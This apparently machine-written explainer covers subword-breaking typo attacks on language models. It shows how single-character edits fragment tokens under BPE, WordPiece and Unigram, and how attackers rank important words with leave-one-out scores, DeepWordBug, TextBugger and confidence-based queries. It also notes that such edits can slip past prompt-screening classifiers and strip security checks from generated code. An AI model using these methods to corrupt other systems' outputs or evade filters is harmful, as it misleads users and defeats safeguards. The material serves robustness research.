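# Subword-breaking edits to prompts: how changing a few characters in important words makes language models fail

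## What the attack is and the terms needed to follow it

A subword-breaking edit is a small spelling change in a prompt, often to a single character, that causes a language model to receive a familiar word as several unfamiliar pieces. An attacker who edits the words that matter most to the answer in this way can make the model answer wrongly, even though a person would still understand the text. Researchers study these edits both as attacks and as a stand-in for ordinary typing mistakes.

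In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) asked DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an open model trained to write code, for a Python function that unpacks an archive into a chosen folder and reports whether it succeeded. The model's function checked that every file would land inside that folder. When they replaced the comma after "otherwise" with a capital V, making "otherwiseV", the model wrote a function without the check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer. The altered word has nothing to do with security. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the model ran on its most predictable setting. Across the three models in the study, three repeated runs on each unaltered prompt gave differing test results in only 2 of 324 cases.

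Sternfeld and colleagues came across the V by altering characters at random and recording which changes mattered. In most cases, only a few of the 18 alterations they tried on a given token affected security. An attacker searches for those alterations instead of relying on chance.

### Prompts, tokens and vocabularies

A prompt is the text that a user or developer sends to a language model. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word only for the instruction ("decide whether this review is positive") and calls the data that follows it the sample (the review itself). The paper points out that one damaged instruction can spoil the answers to every sample it accompanies, while a damaged sample spoils only its own answer.

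Before the model computes anything, a program called a tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are units of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with vocabularies of very different sizes, including Mistral-7B, with about 33,000 entries, and Gemma-2-9B, with about 256,000. Most current models use a subword tokeniser, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into parts. The smallest parts are single characters or bytes, so the tokeniser can spell out any text, including a word nobody has written before.

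The model receives a prompt as a sequence of numbers, each giving a token's position in the vocabulary. It looks up a learned set of values for each number and computes with those values, not with letters. If "problem" is a single token, the model receives one number, which doesn't show that the word starts with a "p". A model can learn the spelling of many tokens during training, but only as a fact about each token.

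If someone types "porblem", which is not in the vocabulary, the tokeniser splits it into shorter tokens, perhaps "por", "ble" and "m" (the exact split depends on the tokeniser). This splitting is called fragmentation. Each token has its own number and its own associations from training. A human sees only two letters out of order, but the model receives several tokens in place of the familiar one for "problem".

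*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on inputs in which every natural word stays in one piece. This is consistent with splitting causing the harm but doesn't show that it does, since texts full of rare words may be harder for other reasons.

### The attack in three steps

Published attacks differ in their details, but most of them follow the same outline.

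1. **Rank the words.** The attacker estimates how much each word contributes to the answer, for instance by removing it and watching how the output changes. An important token is one whose removal or alteration changes the output more than that of most others.
2. **Alter a few characters in the highest-ranked words.** Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, list four basic edits. Applied to "Computer", a swap gives "Comptuer", a substitution "Computnr", a deletion "Compter" and an insertion "Comnputer".
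3. **Check the answer.** If it is still right, the attacker moves on to another edit or another word, and stops when the answer turns wrong or the edits reach a set limit.

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a successful attack on a word problem about how many novels someone wrote. The attack changed "year" to "yar" and "has" to "haas". In its worked solution, the model then reversed the relation between this year's number and last year's and got the wrong answer.

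Here, a targeted edit, as opposed to a random one, changes a word that the attacker chose for its importance. This differs from a "targeted attack", which *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) defines as an attack that forces one particular wrong output. Most attacks with subword-breaking edits are untargeted in that sense, because they succeed if the model gives any wrong answer.

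### The attacker's goal, access and limits

The attacker wants a wrong answer to a text that a human still reads correctly. Studies need to check the human reading as much as the model's error, and some early ones did. In *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers sorted news items by topic with a median accuracy of 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on edited items, all of which had fooled the classifier. In *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts.

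Not every published edit preserves the meaning of the text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which its own attack, Charmer, changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched". The edit changed only one character, but it removed the negation, so a careful reader might change their answer too. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to prevent such cases by rejecting any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary.

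The attacker is usually assumed to have black-box access, which means being able to send inputs and see outputs, but not the model's weights (its learned numbers) or gradients (which show how the output would shift if the input changed slightly). White-box access includes the weights and gradients too. Some black-box systems reveal more than others. The commercial services that Li and colleagues attacked returned a confidence score with each label, so an attacker who saw the score drop from 95% to 80% could tell that an edit was working. A chat model that returns only text gives the attacker less information for choosing the next edit.

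Queries also cost money. The search behind *PromptRobust* needed about 100 passes through a dataset, on average, to produce one adversarial prompt. Zhu and colleagues considered this too expensive to run on GPT-4, so they tested GPT-4 with prompts they had found by attacking ChatGPT. Gan and colleagues used gradients to rank words on open models such as Mistral-7B, then sent the finished typos to closed models. This requires white-box access to some model, but not to the one under attack.

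The edits have to be limited, because anyone can get a wrong answer by scrambling the whole question. One common limit is on the character edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. "Hello" and "Helo" are at distance 1, and "Hello" and "Haloo" are at distance 2. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed a distance of up to 10 on most tasks and 20 on longer news texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues capped the edits at 10% of the characters. Experiments with random typos more often fix a perturbation rate, the share of words (or sometimes characters) that they alter.

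Gan and colleagues limit both the number and the kind of edits. They allow hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, omitting a letter or adding a space. They exclude conspicuous changes such as random capitals, which would rule out "OtherwiseV".

### Who might do this, and when it is only a typo

The attack makes sense only when the person who writes the text and the person who relies on the output have different interests. Li and colleagues give the example of sites that rank films and products partly by running reviews through a sentiment classifier, which gives reviewers a motive to attack the classifier. The same would hold for anyone whose writing a language model scores or sorts. Tampering with a shared instruction would require more access but could do more damage.

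Outside such settings, the same strings are just mistakes. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which concerns people who handle legal matters without a lawyer, tested models on multiple-choice law questions with a typo in every second, third or fourth word. "Legal", for example, might appear as "lgal", "elgal" or "lehal". The effect varied by model. One small model, gpt-4.1-nano, began several answers with "Likely a typo...", although the prompt had asked for only the choice.

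A reader can't tell from one misspelt word whether it was an attack or a slip. The difference is in how that word came to be edited, and it has a large effect on the results. Gan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on a set of mathematics problems with four edits per question. Its accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.2% when they placed typos at random, and to 27.1% when they searched for damaging ones. Random placement measures the average effect of careless typing, whereas a search aims to find something close to the worst case, so a result from one kind of experiment is a poor guide to the other.

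*PromptRobust* falls between the two, because it uses attack algorithms to imitate the errors of ordinary users. People could make these typos, but the algorithms selected them for how much they hurt the model's performance, so the paper's figures probably overstate how much ordinary typos hurt it.

### How researchers measure the damage

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered inputs. A loss of accuracy can be stated in percentage points or relative to the starting level, and the two can give quite different impressions. Zhu and colleagues mistyped one character in a tenth of the words in a set of mathematics problems:

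| Model | Clean accuracy | With typos | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 13.9 | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 12.1 | 30% |

Qwen lost slightly more points than Mistral, but Mistral lost nearly twice as large a share of its original score. *PromptRobust* reports this relative loss, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the score after the edit to the score before it. The value is negative when an edit improves the score.

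The attack success rate is the share of a model's initially correct answers that the attack can make wrong by editing the input. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the attack overturns 20 of those. The attack success rate is 25%, and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, a relative loss of 25%. The two percentages match because the attacker left the other 20 questions alone. Random edits to every question can also turn wrong answers into right ones, as some did in the experiments of Sternfeld and colleagues, and the fall in accuracy then understates how many right answers were lost. A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the limits on the attacker, since an attacker allowed ten edits will succeed more often than an attacker allowed one.

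Code generation is usually measured by pass@1, the share of programming tasks for which the first program generated passes all tests. A program that passes can still be insecure. In tests by Sternfeld and colleagues using unaltered Python prompts, Qwen3-Coder produced working code for 88% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 56%.

Four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, recur in this research:

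- GSM8K contains school-level mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve.
- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage that comes with the question.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions from written descriptions and runs tests on the results.

Guessing scores about 50% on BoolQ and 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, but almost 0% on GSM8K. A model whose accuracy has dropped to 55% is therefore doing little better than guessing on BoolQ but still shows real ability on GSM8K.

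### From small classifiers to prompts

The method is older than today's chat models. HotFlip, from 2018, used white-box access to a small news classifier that processed text one character at a time. In a report on the centenary of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Also in 2018, Gao and colleagues showed with their DeepWordBug algorithm that black-box access was enough. TextBugger, presented at a security conference in February 2019, extended the approach to commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon.

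*PromptRobust* then applied DeepWordBug, TextBugger and five other attacks to the instructions given to large language models, and Gan and colleagues later edited the questions themselves. Classifiers that screen prompts also work on tokens, so character edits can affect them too.

The older results don't carry over directly, because the inputs have changed. Many early classifiers used a dictionary of whole words and replaced any misspelt word with the same "unknown" entry. As Gao and colleagues explained, a single typo could in effect delete a word from the text. A subword tokeniser can represent any string, so a model given "herat" instead of "heart" still receives tokens for the word, though not the usual one.

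## How one changed character alters the token sequence

The tokens in a misspelt word depend on the tokeniser's segmentation method, its rule for splitting words. Most subword tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), WordPiece or Unigram, and the same typo can produce different tokens under each.

### Byte-pair encoding

BPE began as a data-compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words, because translation models at the time had a fixed vocabulary and could not translate words outside it.

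In training, a program splits every word in a large body of text into characters, counts the neighbouring pairs, and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this, often tens of thousands of times. Each join, called a merge, adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the program stores the merges in order. Common words end up as single entries because the program eventually joins all their parts.

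The tokeniser splits new text into characters, then applies the stored merges in order of rank. Sennrich and colleagues give an example with merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Two merges build "low" and two build "er" at the end of a word. The word "lower" never occurred in the training text, but the merges turn it into "low" and "er". This split is useful because both pieces are meaningful. The same procedure splits a typo into pieces that rarely mean anything.

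*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) describes a procedure that finds the highest-ranked merge that applies anywhere in the text, applies it at the leftmost place, and repeats until no merge applies. Token length does not affect which merge is chosen. Suppose the merges are b+c, a+b, c+d and ab+cd, ranked in that order. The string "abcd" becomes "a", "bc", "d" instead of one token, because b+c is applied first and uses up the letters that a+b and c+d need. A typo can block a merge in a real word the same way, when the new letter merges with a neighbour that the original word needed for another merge.

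Two popular tokenisers, SentencePiece and Hugging Face's, apply the merges in slightly different ways. Berglund and van der Merwe proved that both produce the same tokens for any merge list learned from text in the usual way, so the effect of an edit depends on the list and not on which program applies it.

Since the rule searches the whole text, one edit could in principle change tokens far away. Most tokenisers prevent this by first splitting the text at spaces, a step called pre-tokenisation, and merging only within the resulting chunks. A typo inside an English word therefore usually doesn't change the tokens of neighbouring words. An edit can affect more of the text in Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, and in "minified" program code, which has no unnecessary spaces.

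### WordPiece

WordPiece, the tokenisation method used by Google's early language model BERT, splits a word by longest match first instead of replaying merges (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). It starts at the left end of the word, takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits, and continues from where that entry ends. "Johanson" might become "johan" and "-son", where the hyphen marks an entry that can only continue a word.

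Song and colleagues use a made-up vocabulary to show how much changing one letter can alter the tokens. The vocabulary contains "abcdx", "a", "-b", "-c", "-cdy" and "-dz", so the word "abcdx" is a single token. If someone replaces the final "x" with "z", the longest match at the start of the word is only "a", and the original token is replaced by four different ones: "a", "-b", "-c" and "-dz".

If someone deletes the "x" instead, the tokeniser matches "a", "-b" and "-c" but finds no entry for the remaining "d". WordPiece then discards these pieces and replaces the whole word with one "unknown" token. Older whole-word classifiers do the same with misspelt words, but ordinary English typos should rarely cause this in a subword model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, counted the continuation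 entries in a vocabulary of this type and found all 26 letters among them.

Their count also helps explain why typos produce such short pieces. The vocabulary had 438 of the 676 possible two-letter continuations (65%), 8% of the three-letter ones, and 1,573 of the 456,976 four-letter ones (0.3%). Entries longer than three letters are nearly all strings that occur often in real text. A misplaced letter usually turns such a string into one the vocabulary lacks, so the tokeniser falls back on shorter entries.

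### Unigram

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, introduced a method that compares whole segmentations instead of building one step by step. Every vocabulary entry has a probability, and the probability of a segmentation is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

The tokeniser outputs the segmentation with the highest product, using a search algorithm that finds it without listing every possibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "return" has probability 1/10,000, "re" has 1/500 and "turn" has 1/2,000. The tokeniser outputs the single token, because "re" followed by "turn" has a probability of only one in a million. If someone types "rexturn", no segmentation can contain "return", so the tokeniser outputs the most probable combination of other pieces. Extra pieces tend to lower the product, so the result still tends to contain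 long pieces where the vocabulary has matching ones.

Training works in the opposite direction from BPE, starting with a very large vocabulary of characters and frequent strings and shrinking it. The program estimates the probability of each entry and calculates how much worse the vocabulary would fit the training text without it. It keeps the most useful entries, perhaps 80% of the total, and repeats until the vocabulary is small enough. It never removes single characters, so the tokenizer can still spell out new words.

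Kudo lists five ways of splitting "Hello world" using the same vocabulary, including "Hell", "o", "world" and "H", "ello", "world". A person would see the same text each time, but the model would receive a different sequence of numbers. The sequence a tokeniser normally produces for a text is called its canonical tokenisation, and giving the model a different sequence for the same text is called retokenisation.

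Chirkova and Troshin (2023), in *CODEBPE*, found that BPE and Unigram split 80% of variable and function names identically. The two methods differed on "isInstantiated", for instance, which Unigram split into "is", "Instantiate", "d" and BPE into "isIn", "stanti", "ated". An attacker who knows which edit breaks a word under one tokeniser can't assume that it breaks the word the same way under another.

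The text used to train the tokeniser also affects how a misspelled word is split. In *TokSuite*, a comparison of models that differ only in their tokenisers, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that a tokeniser trained on web pages may well have "teh" as a single token, because people mistype "the" so often. A very common typo may therefore cause no splitting.

### A worked example

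This merge list is invented and far shorter than a real one. Its merges, in order, are r+e, t+u, tu+r, tur+n, and re+turn. All other letters stay on their own.

Given "return", the tokeniser starts with six letters and applies each merge in turn:

1. r+e gives re, t, u, r, n.
2. t+u gives re, tu, r, n.
3. tu+r gives re, tur, n.
4. tur+n gives re, turn.
5. re+turn gives return.

If someone deletes the "u" from "return", the r+e merge still applies, but t+u doesn't. The three later merges depend on "tu", so they can't apply either, and the tokeniser outputs re, t, r, n.

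The token edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the old sequence into the new one. Turning the single token "return" into re, t, r, n takes one substitution and three insertions, so the distance is 4.

| Edit | Text | Tokens | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | return | return | 0 |
| Delete "u" | retrn | re, t, r, n | 4 |
| Replace "t" with "y" | reyurn | re, y, u, r, n | 5 |
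| Insert "x" after "retu" | retuxrn | re, tu, x, r, n | 5 |
| Insert "x" after "re" | rexturn | re, x, turn | 3 |
| Add "x" at the end | returnx | return, x | 1 |

The last three rows insert the same letter into the same word, with distances of 5, 3 and 1. Across all positions, the distance ranges from 1 to 6. An "x" between "t" and "u" gives six tokens (re, t, x, u, r, n) and a distance of 6, because it blocks the merge that the rest of "turn" depends on. An "x" at the front leaves "return" whole, so the distance is 1. Deleting one letter gives a distance of 2 to 4, depending on the letter, and replacing one with "y" gives 3 to 5.

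The position of an edit therefore matters at least as much as its type. All of these strings are one character edit away from "return", so a limit on character edits is a poor guide to how much the token sequence can change.

In the example, "x" and "y" never merge with anything, which is unrealistic. In a real vocabulary, a new letter often joins a neighbour, which keeps the number of pieces down. Liu and colleagues report that "boston" is a single token, while "bosfon" becomes three tokens, "bo", "-sf" and "-on". The "f" has joined the "s" before it.

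### Deleting characters

A deletion removes a letter that one or more merges needed. In the invented example, deleting the first "r" leaves "e" and "turn", so most of the word stays in one familiar piece. Deleting the "t" leaves "re", "u", "r" and "n". Most people would still read "retrn", which is missing the "u", as "return" in a sentence. Short words are riskier because dropping one letter can leave a different word, as when "not" becomes "no".

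A deletion can also produce a single token that is almost useless to the model. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of "safeguar", which BPE created as a step toward "safeguard". A later merge absorbed every occurrence of "safeguar" in their training text into the full word, so it never appeared as a separate token when the translation model was trained. Leaving the "d" off "safeguard" would produce exactly that token. The token edit distance would be only 1, but the model would have learned nothing about the new token. Sennrich and colleagues saw no such case in their tests, but they suggested undoing merges until every piece is a token that appeared in training.

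Deleting a space can change a word's tokens without changing its letters, because tokenisers record where words begin. According to Liu and colleagues, BERT's tokeniser marks the pieces that continue a word, while those of RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, three similar models, mark the pieces that start one. Either way, "the" at the start of a word and "the" in the middle of one are different tokens, so "the" can lose its usual token when someone types "returnthe".

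### Inserting letters, spaces and invisible characters

Inserting a letter keeps all the original letters but can separate two of them. An insertion in the middle of a word can block several merges, while one at the edge may have little effect. Doubling a letter is the least conspicuous kind of insertion, and its effect depends on which letter is doubled. Under the invented merge list, "returnn" becomes return, n, while "retturn" becomes re, t, turn.

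An inserted space splits a word before the merges start, because pre-tokenisation treats the two halves as separate words. For example, "re turn" becomes "re" and "turn", two common pieces that together suggest something other than "return". Someone reading quickly might not notice the space.

Sometimes adding a space makes the tokens more natural. *TokDrift* (2025), a study of models that write and edit code, gives the example of a call to a function named "factorial". Without a space after the dot, the tokeniser merges the dot with the first part of the name and produces ".factor" and "ial". With the space, it produces "." and "factorial" (with its leading space). The program does the same thing in both versions. Both tokens change, so the token edit distance is 2, but comparing token counts would not reveal the change because there are two tokens in each version.

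Invisible characters are the hardest for a person to spot. TextAttack, a software library of attacks on language models, includes an edit that embeds control characters such as backspace, delete and carriage return, which leave the text looking much the same on screen. A cleaning step could remove these characters before they reach the tokeniser. Song and colleagues, for example, describe WordPiece as working on text that another program has already cleaned and normalised. Without such cleaning, a tokeniser with byte fallback, whose vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, would turn the hidden character into tokens. The character could then separate two letters, as the "x" did in "return".

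Adding whole words is a useful comparison because it lengthens the prompt without changing the tokens of the original words. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which are themselves familiar tokens.

### Substituting characters

A substitution removes a letter that the merges depended on and puts another in its place, which is why replacing the "t" in "return" did more damage than deleting it (5 against 4).

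Most studies of typing errors replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard, as in "reyurn" for "return" or Zhu and colleagues' "reaspn" for "reason". But the definition of a typo varies between experiments. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) allows only neighbouring keys and doubled letters, so "a" may become "q", "w", "s", "z", "x" or "aa", and excludes deletions and swaps. Two papers may therefore report results for "typos" after making quite different edits, even at the same perturbation rate.

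Look-alike substitutions are much harder to see. Liu and colleagues' attack changed "economy" to "econ0my", with a zero, in a news item that the classifier then labeled science and technology instead of business. Scanning software makes similar substitutions by accident, such as reading "rn" as "m". That would turn "return" into "retum", which the invented merge list splits into "re", "tu" and "m".

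Some substitutions are invisible to readers. *TokSuite* includes text in which a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin "a". The two letters look identical in most fonts, but a computer stores them as different characters, and merges learned from English words apply only to the Latin one. A Cyrillic "е" in "return" would split the word into the tokens r, е, and turn. Careful proofreading won't catch the change, but a program that checks for mixed alphabets could.

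### Swapping adjacent letters

Swapping two adjacent letters can disrupt tokenisation the most, although it keeps every letter and often looks like the mildest edit. Swapping "e" and "t" in "return" gives "rteurn", which breaks both r+e and t+u, so none of the five merges applies. The word becomes six single-letter tokens, with a distance of 6, higher than for any deletion or substitution in the same word. Swapping the first two letters gives e, r, turn, with a distance of 3.

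Most papers define character edit distance without a swap operation, so swapping two characters counts as two edits. A study that allows one edit per word may therefore exclude swaps or count them differently. Some swaps turn one real word into another, such as "form" into "from". This probably replaces one familiar token with another without splitting the word, but it changes the sentence's meaning for both people and the model.

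### A published illustration: "atlanta"

Liu and colleagues illustrate all of these edits on a single word. They cut "atlanta" into "at", "-lan", "-ta" and show that replacing the middle piece reproduces each kind of typo:

- Substitution: "atlauta", with "-lau" in the middle.
- Insertion: "atlaneta", with "-lane".
- Deletion: "atlnta", with "-ln".

A fourth example, "atnalta", exchanges the "l" and the "n", which aren't adjacent, and again replaces the middle piece.

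In this picture every typo has a token edit distance of only 1, which looks much milder than the example with "return". The distance is small because Liu and colleagues chose the starting split to suit their attack. The attack is a white-box method that uses gradients, which are available for tokens but not for letters. It therefore cuts a correctly spelled word into at least three pieces, more than the model's tokeniser normally would, and searches for a better middle piece. If the normal tokeniser keeps "atlanta" whole, as it does "boston", the change from "atlanta" to "at", "-lau", "-ta" has a distance of 3.

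The attack joins its chosen pieces into ordinary text, which the model's tokeniser then splits again. For 31.2% of the words, the new pieces differed from the chosen ones. For example, "bo", "-sl", "-on" became "bos", "-lon". This made only about 3% of the attacks fail, so an attacker apparently doesn't need precise control over the pieces, as long as the familiar token is gone.

In the same study, people labeled the original and edited texts. On ATIS, a set of requests for flight information, the attack changed about two characters per targeted name or phrase, and people's score fell from 97.2 to 94.5. On AG News, it changed about 17 characters per item, and their score fell from 90.3 to 80.8. The lighter edits therefore left the meaning nearly intact, but the heavier ones confused some human readers too. People noticed more than 90% of the altered words in both sets.

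### How much of the token sequence changes in practice

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, a study published in August 2026, measured the disturbance on ordinary text. They compared character noise, which replaces each character with a random one at a given rate, with word dropout, which removes each word at the same rate. They divided the token edit distance by the number of tokens in the clean text, so a value of 0.70 means 70 token changes for every 100 original tokens. At a rate of 10%, the results were:

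| Tokeniser | Word dropout | Character noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

MiniLM, BGE and GTR-T5 turn sentences into lists of numbers for search and comparison, while the other three are families of text-generating models. In the word-dropout column, removing a tenth of the words removes about a tenth of the tokens, as expected. Character noise disturbed the sequence several times as much under every tokeniser. At higher rates the ratio fell towards 4, which gives the paper's overall range of 4 to 10.

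Those ratios compare character changes and word dropout at equal rates, but the same rate damages more words when it applies to characters. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error, whereas word dropout at that rate removes only 10% of words. This difference explains much of the gap. Tao and colleagues found that a single character change altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while a single word deletion altered 1.0 to 1.7. A character change still alters more tokens than a word deletion, but by a factor well below the 6 to 10 in the table.

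The arrangement of the errors also mattered. When Tao and colleagues kept the share of altered characters fixed but grouped the errors into runs of 12, the disturbance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36. A long run ruins a few words and leaves the others intact, while almost every scattered error breaks a new word. An attacker limited to ten character edits can therefore break more tokens by spreading them over ten words than by putting them into two.

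But breaking more tokens doesn't always do more harm. Tao and colleagues compared edits with the same token edit distance and found that removing or changing a word shifted the model's internal representation of the text about three times as far as altering characters did. They conclude that token edit distance explains much of the effect of character noise, but not all of it. It measures how many tokens changed, regardless of their meaning, so splitting "the" into three pieces counts the same as splitting "not" into three.

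## Finding the important tokens without access to the model's internals

An attacker who can make only a few edits needs to know which words the model relies on, because splitting "not" into pieces can change an answer, while splitting "the" usually has little effect. The standard method is to remove one word at a time and see how the output changes.

### The leave-one-out score

The leave-one-out score of word i in a prompt x is

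I(i) = p(correct answer | x) − p(correct answer | x without word i)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A high score means that removing the word greatly lowers p.

Suppose a classifier has to label the review "The food arrived cold and tasteless" as positive or negative. It gives the correct label, negative, a probability of 0.94. Deleting each word in turn might give these results (all the numbers are invented):

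| Deleted word | p(negative) without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| food | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| arrived | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| cold | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| and | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| tasteless | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The attacker would misspell "tasteless" first and "cold" next. "Arrived" has a slightly negative score because the classifier is a little more confident without it. The ranking takes seven queries, one for the full sentence and one for each of its six words.

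The score understates the importance of words that support the same label. "Cold" scores only 0.13, partly because "tasteless" still marks the review as negative when "cold" is deleted. If deleting both words lowered the probability to 0.20, the joint loss would be 0.74, well above 0.49, the sum of their scores. An attacker who ranks the words only once, at the start, will miss this combined effect.

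Deleting a word can also affect a model differently from misspelling it. The difference hardly mattered for older classifiers with whole-word dictionaries, but a subword model may infer a misspelt word's meaning from its pieces and the context. A word can therefore get a high score when deleted even if none of the typos the attacker tries make the model fail.

Deleting a word from a mathematics problem can change the right answer. "Ann has twice as many apples as Ben" becomes a different problem without "twice", so a good model should stop giving the old answer. The score correctly identifies "twice" as a word the model uses, but it doesn't show that a typo in that word would do any harm.

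### When the model returns only text

Many chat services return an answer without any probabilities. The most direct substitute is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answer is right, but this takes many queries. If the true probability is 0.8 and the attacker takes 20 samples, the estimate is typically off by about 0.09, and the difference between two such estimates by about 0.13. The effect of a word like "cold" would be too small to detect. Reducing the typical error of a difference to 0.025 takes about 500 samples per version of the prompt, or more than 30,000 queries to rank 60 words.

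Sampling doesn't help if the service always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Each deletion then either flips the answer or leaves it unchanged, so most words tie with an importance score of zero.

An attacker who targets a shared instruction can use a task score instead. They delete one word at a time from the instruction, run a set of questions with known answers, and measure how far accuracy falls. With 200 questions, ranking a 30-word instruction takes 31 × 200 = 6,200 queries, including one run with the unedited instruction. For programming tasks, the share of tests that the generated program passes gives a finer signal than pass or fail.

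Prompting the model to state its confidence uses fewer resources. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) had models add a confidence figure to each answer, as in "A, 80%", and used that figure in place of the probability. The paper adapted TextBugger this way, ranking each word by how far the stated confidence fell when the word was removed. One set-up sampled several responses, averaged the stated confidences and took the most common answer.

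Across all of Obadinma and Zhu's attacks, some of which didn't use typos, average confidence fell by up to 30%, and in the most extreme case every answer that had been right changed. Most of the tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now old models. Obadinma and Zhu also point out a weakness of using a model's stated confidence in place of its real probabilities. If an attacker lowers the real probability of the correct label far enough, another label must become the most likely, but a model can state a lower confidence and still give the same answer.

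Some services also show users which words influenced a decision, for example by colouring them. In *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) turned such displays into importance scores, so their attack, AdvChar, can rank words without probabilities or gradients. It changed two characters per text on average, and its best success rates against older classifiers such as BERT were 79% to 80%, depending on the dataset. The method works only where a service shows its explanations.

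### Borrowing scores from an open model

An attacker can also rank the words on an open model, where probabilities and gradients are available, and use the closed model only to test the edits. In most published tests, researchers prepare the whole edited text on one model before sending it to another.

How well this works depends on how similar the models are. Gao and colleagues moved edited texts between four versions of the same kind of classifier, and accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found considerably lower success rates when the target differed from the model they had attacked. One likely reason is that two models can split the same typo into different tokens. The ranking may transfer better than the typo, since "tasteless" should affect any model's output on the review, but these experiments didn't test the two separately.

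### DeepWordBug: rank once, then edit

DeepWordBug, the 2018 algorithm of Gao and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Give every word an importance score.
2. Sort the words from highest to lowest.
3. Change a letter in the top word, then in the next, and continue until the edits reach a set limit.

The published algorithm doesn't check the model's answer between edits. It spends the whole edit allowance and returns the result.

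Gao and colleagues tried four ways of scoring. For the word "cold" in the review above, with F standing for the classifier's score for its original label, they are:

- **Replace-1:** F of the full sentence, minus F of the sentence with "cold" replaced by the "unknown" entry.
- **Temporal head:** F("The food arrived cold") − F("The food arrived").
- **Temporal tail:** F("cold and tasteless") − F("and tasteless").
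- **Combined:** the head score plus the tail score, with a weight that sets how much the tail counts.

Replace-1 is nearly the same as leave-one-out, and for a classifier with a whole-word dictionary, it measures exactly the effect of a typo. The temporal scores suit recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order.

For a 60-word text, Replace-1 takes 61 queries and the combined score takes about 120. Both numbers grow in proportion to the length of the text. Choosing the edits takes no more queries, because the algorithm changes letters at random.

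With up to 30 character edits per text, using the temporal tail score to choose what to edit reduced a word-based classifier's accuracy by 68% relative to its starting level, averaged over eight datasets. Against a classifier that read single characters, Replace-1 reduced accuracy the most, by 49%. Using the temporal head score reduced that classifier's accuracy by 11%, no more than choosing characters at random did.

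Gao and colleagues report accuracy, not attack success rates. Li and colleagues later used DeepWordBug on film reviews to attack ten sentiment-analysis services and models. It changed a tenth of the words and succeeded on 9.5% to 79.6% of the reviews, depending on the target.

### TextBugger: find the sentence, then the word

The black-box version of TextBugger saves queries by narrowing down the text first:

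1. Send each sentence on its own and record the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the whole document. Drop any sentence that gets a different label, and sort the rest by confidence.
2. In the top sentence, compute the leave-one-out score of each word.
3. For the highest-ranked word, make five altered versions and keep the one that lowers the confidence most.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next word, and then to the next sentence. Give up if the text's measured similarity to the original falls below 0.8.

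Four of TextBugger's five versions of a word are character edits: inserting a space, deleting a character, swapping two characters, and replacing a character with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard. The fifth replaces the word with one of similar meaning, so TextBugger's success rates don't measure character edits alone. The deletions and swaps leave the first and last letters in place, which helps people read the word.

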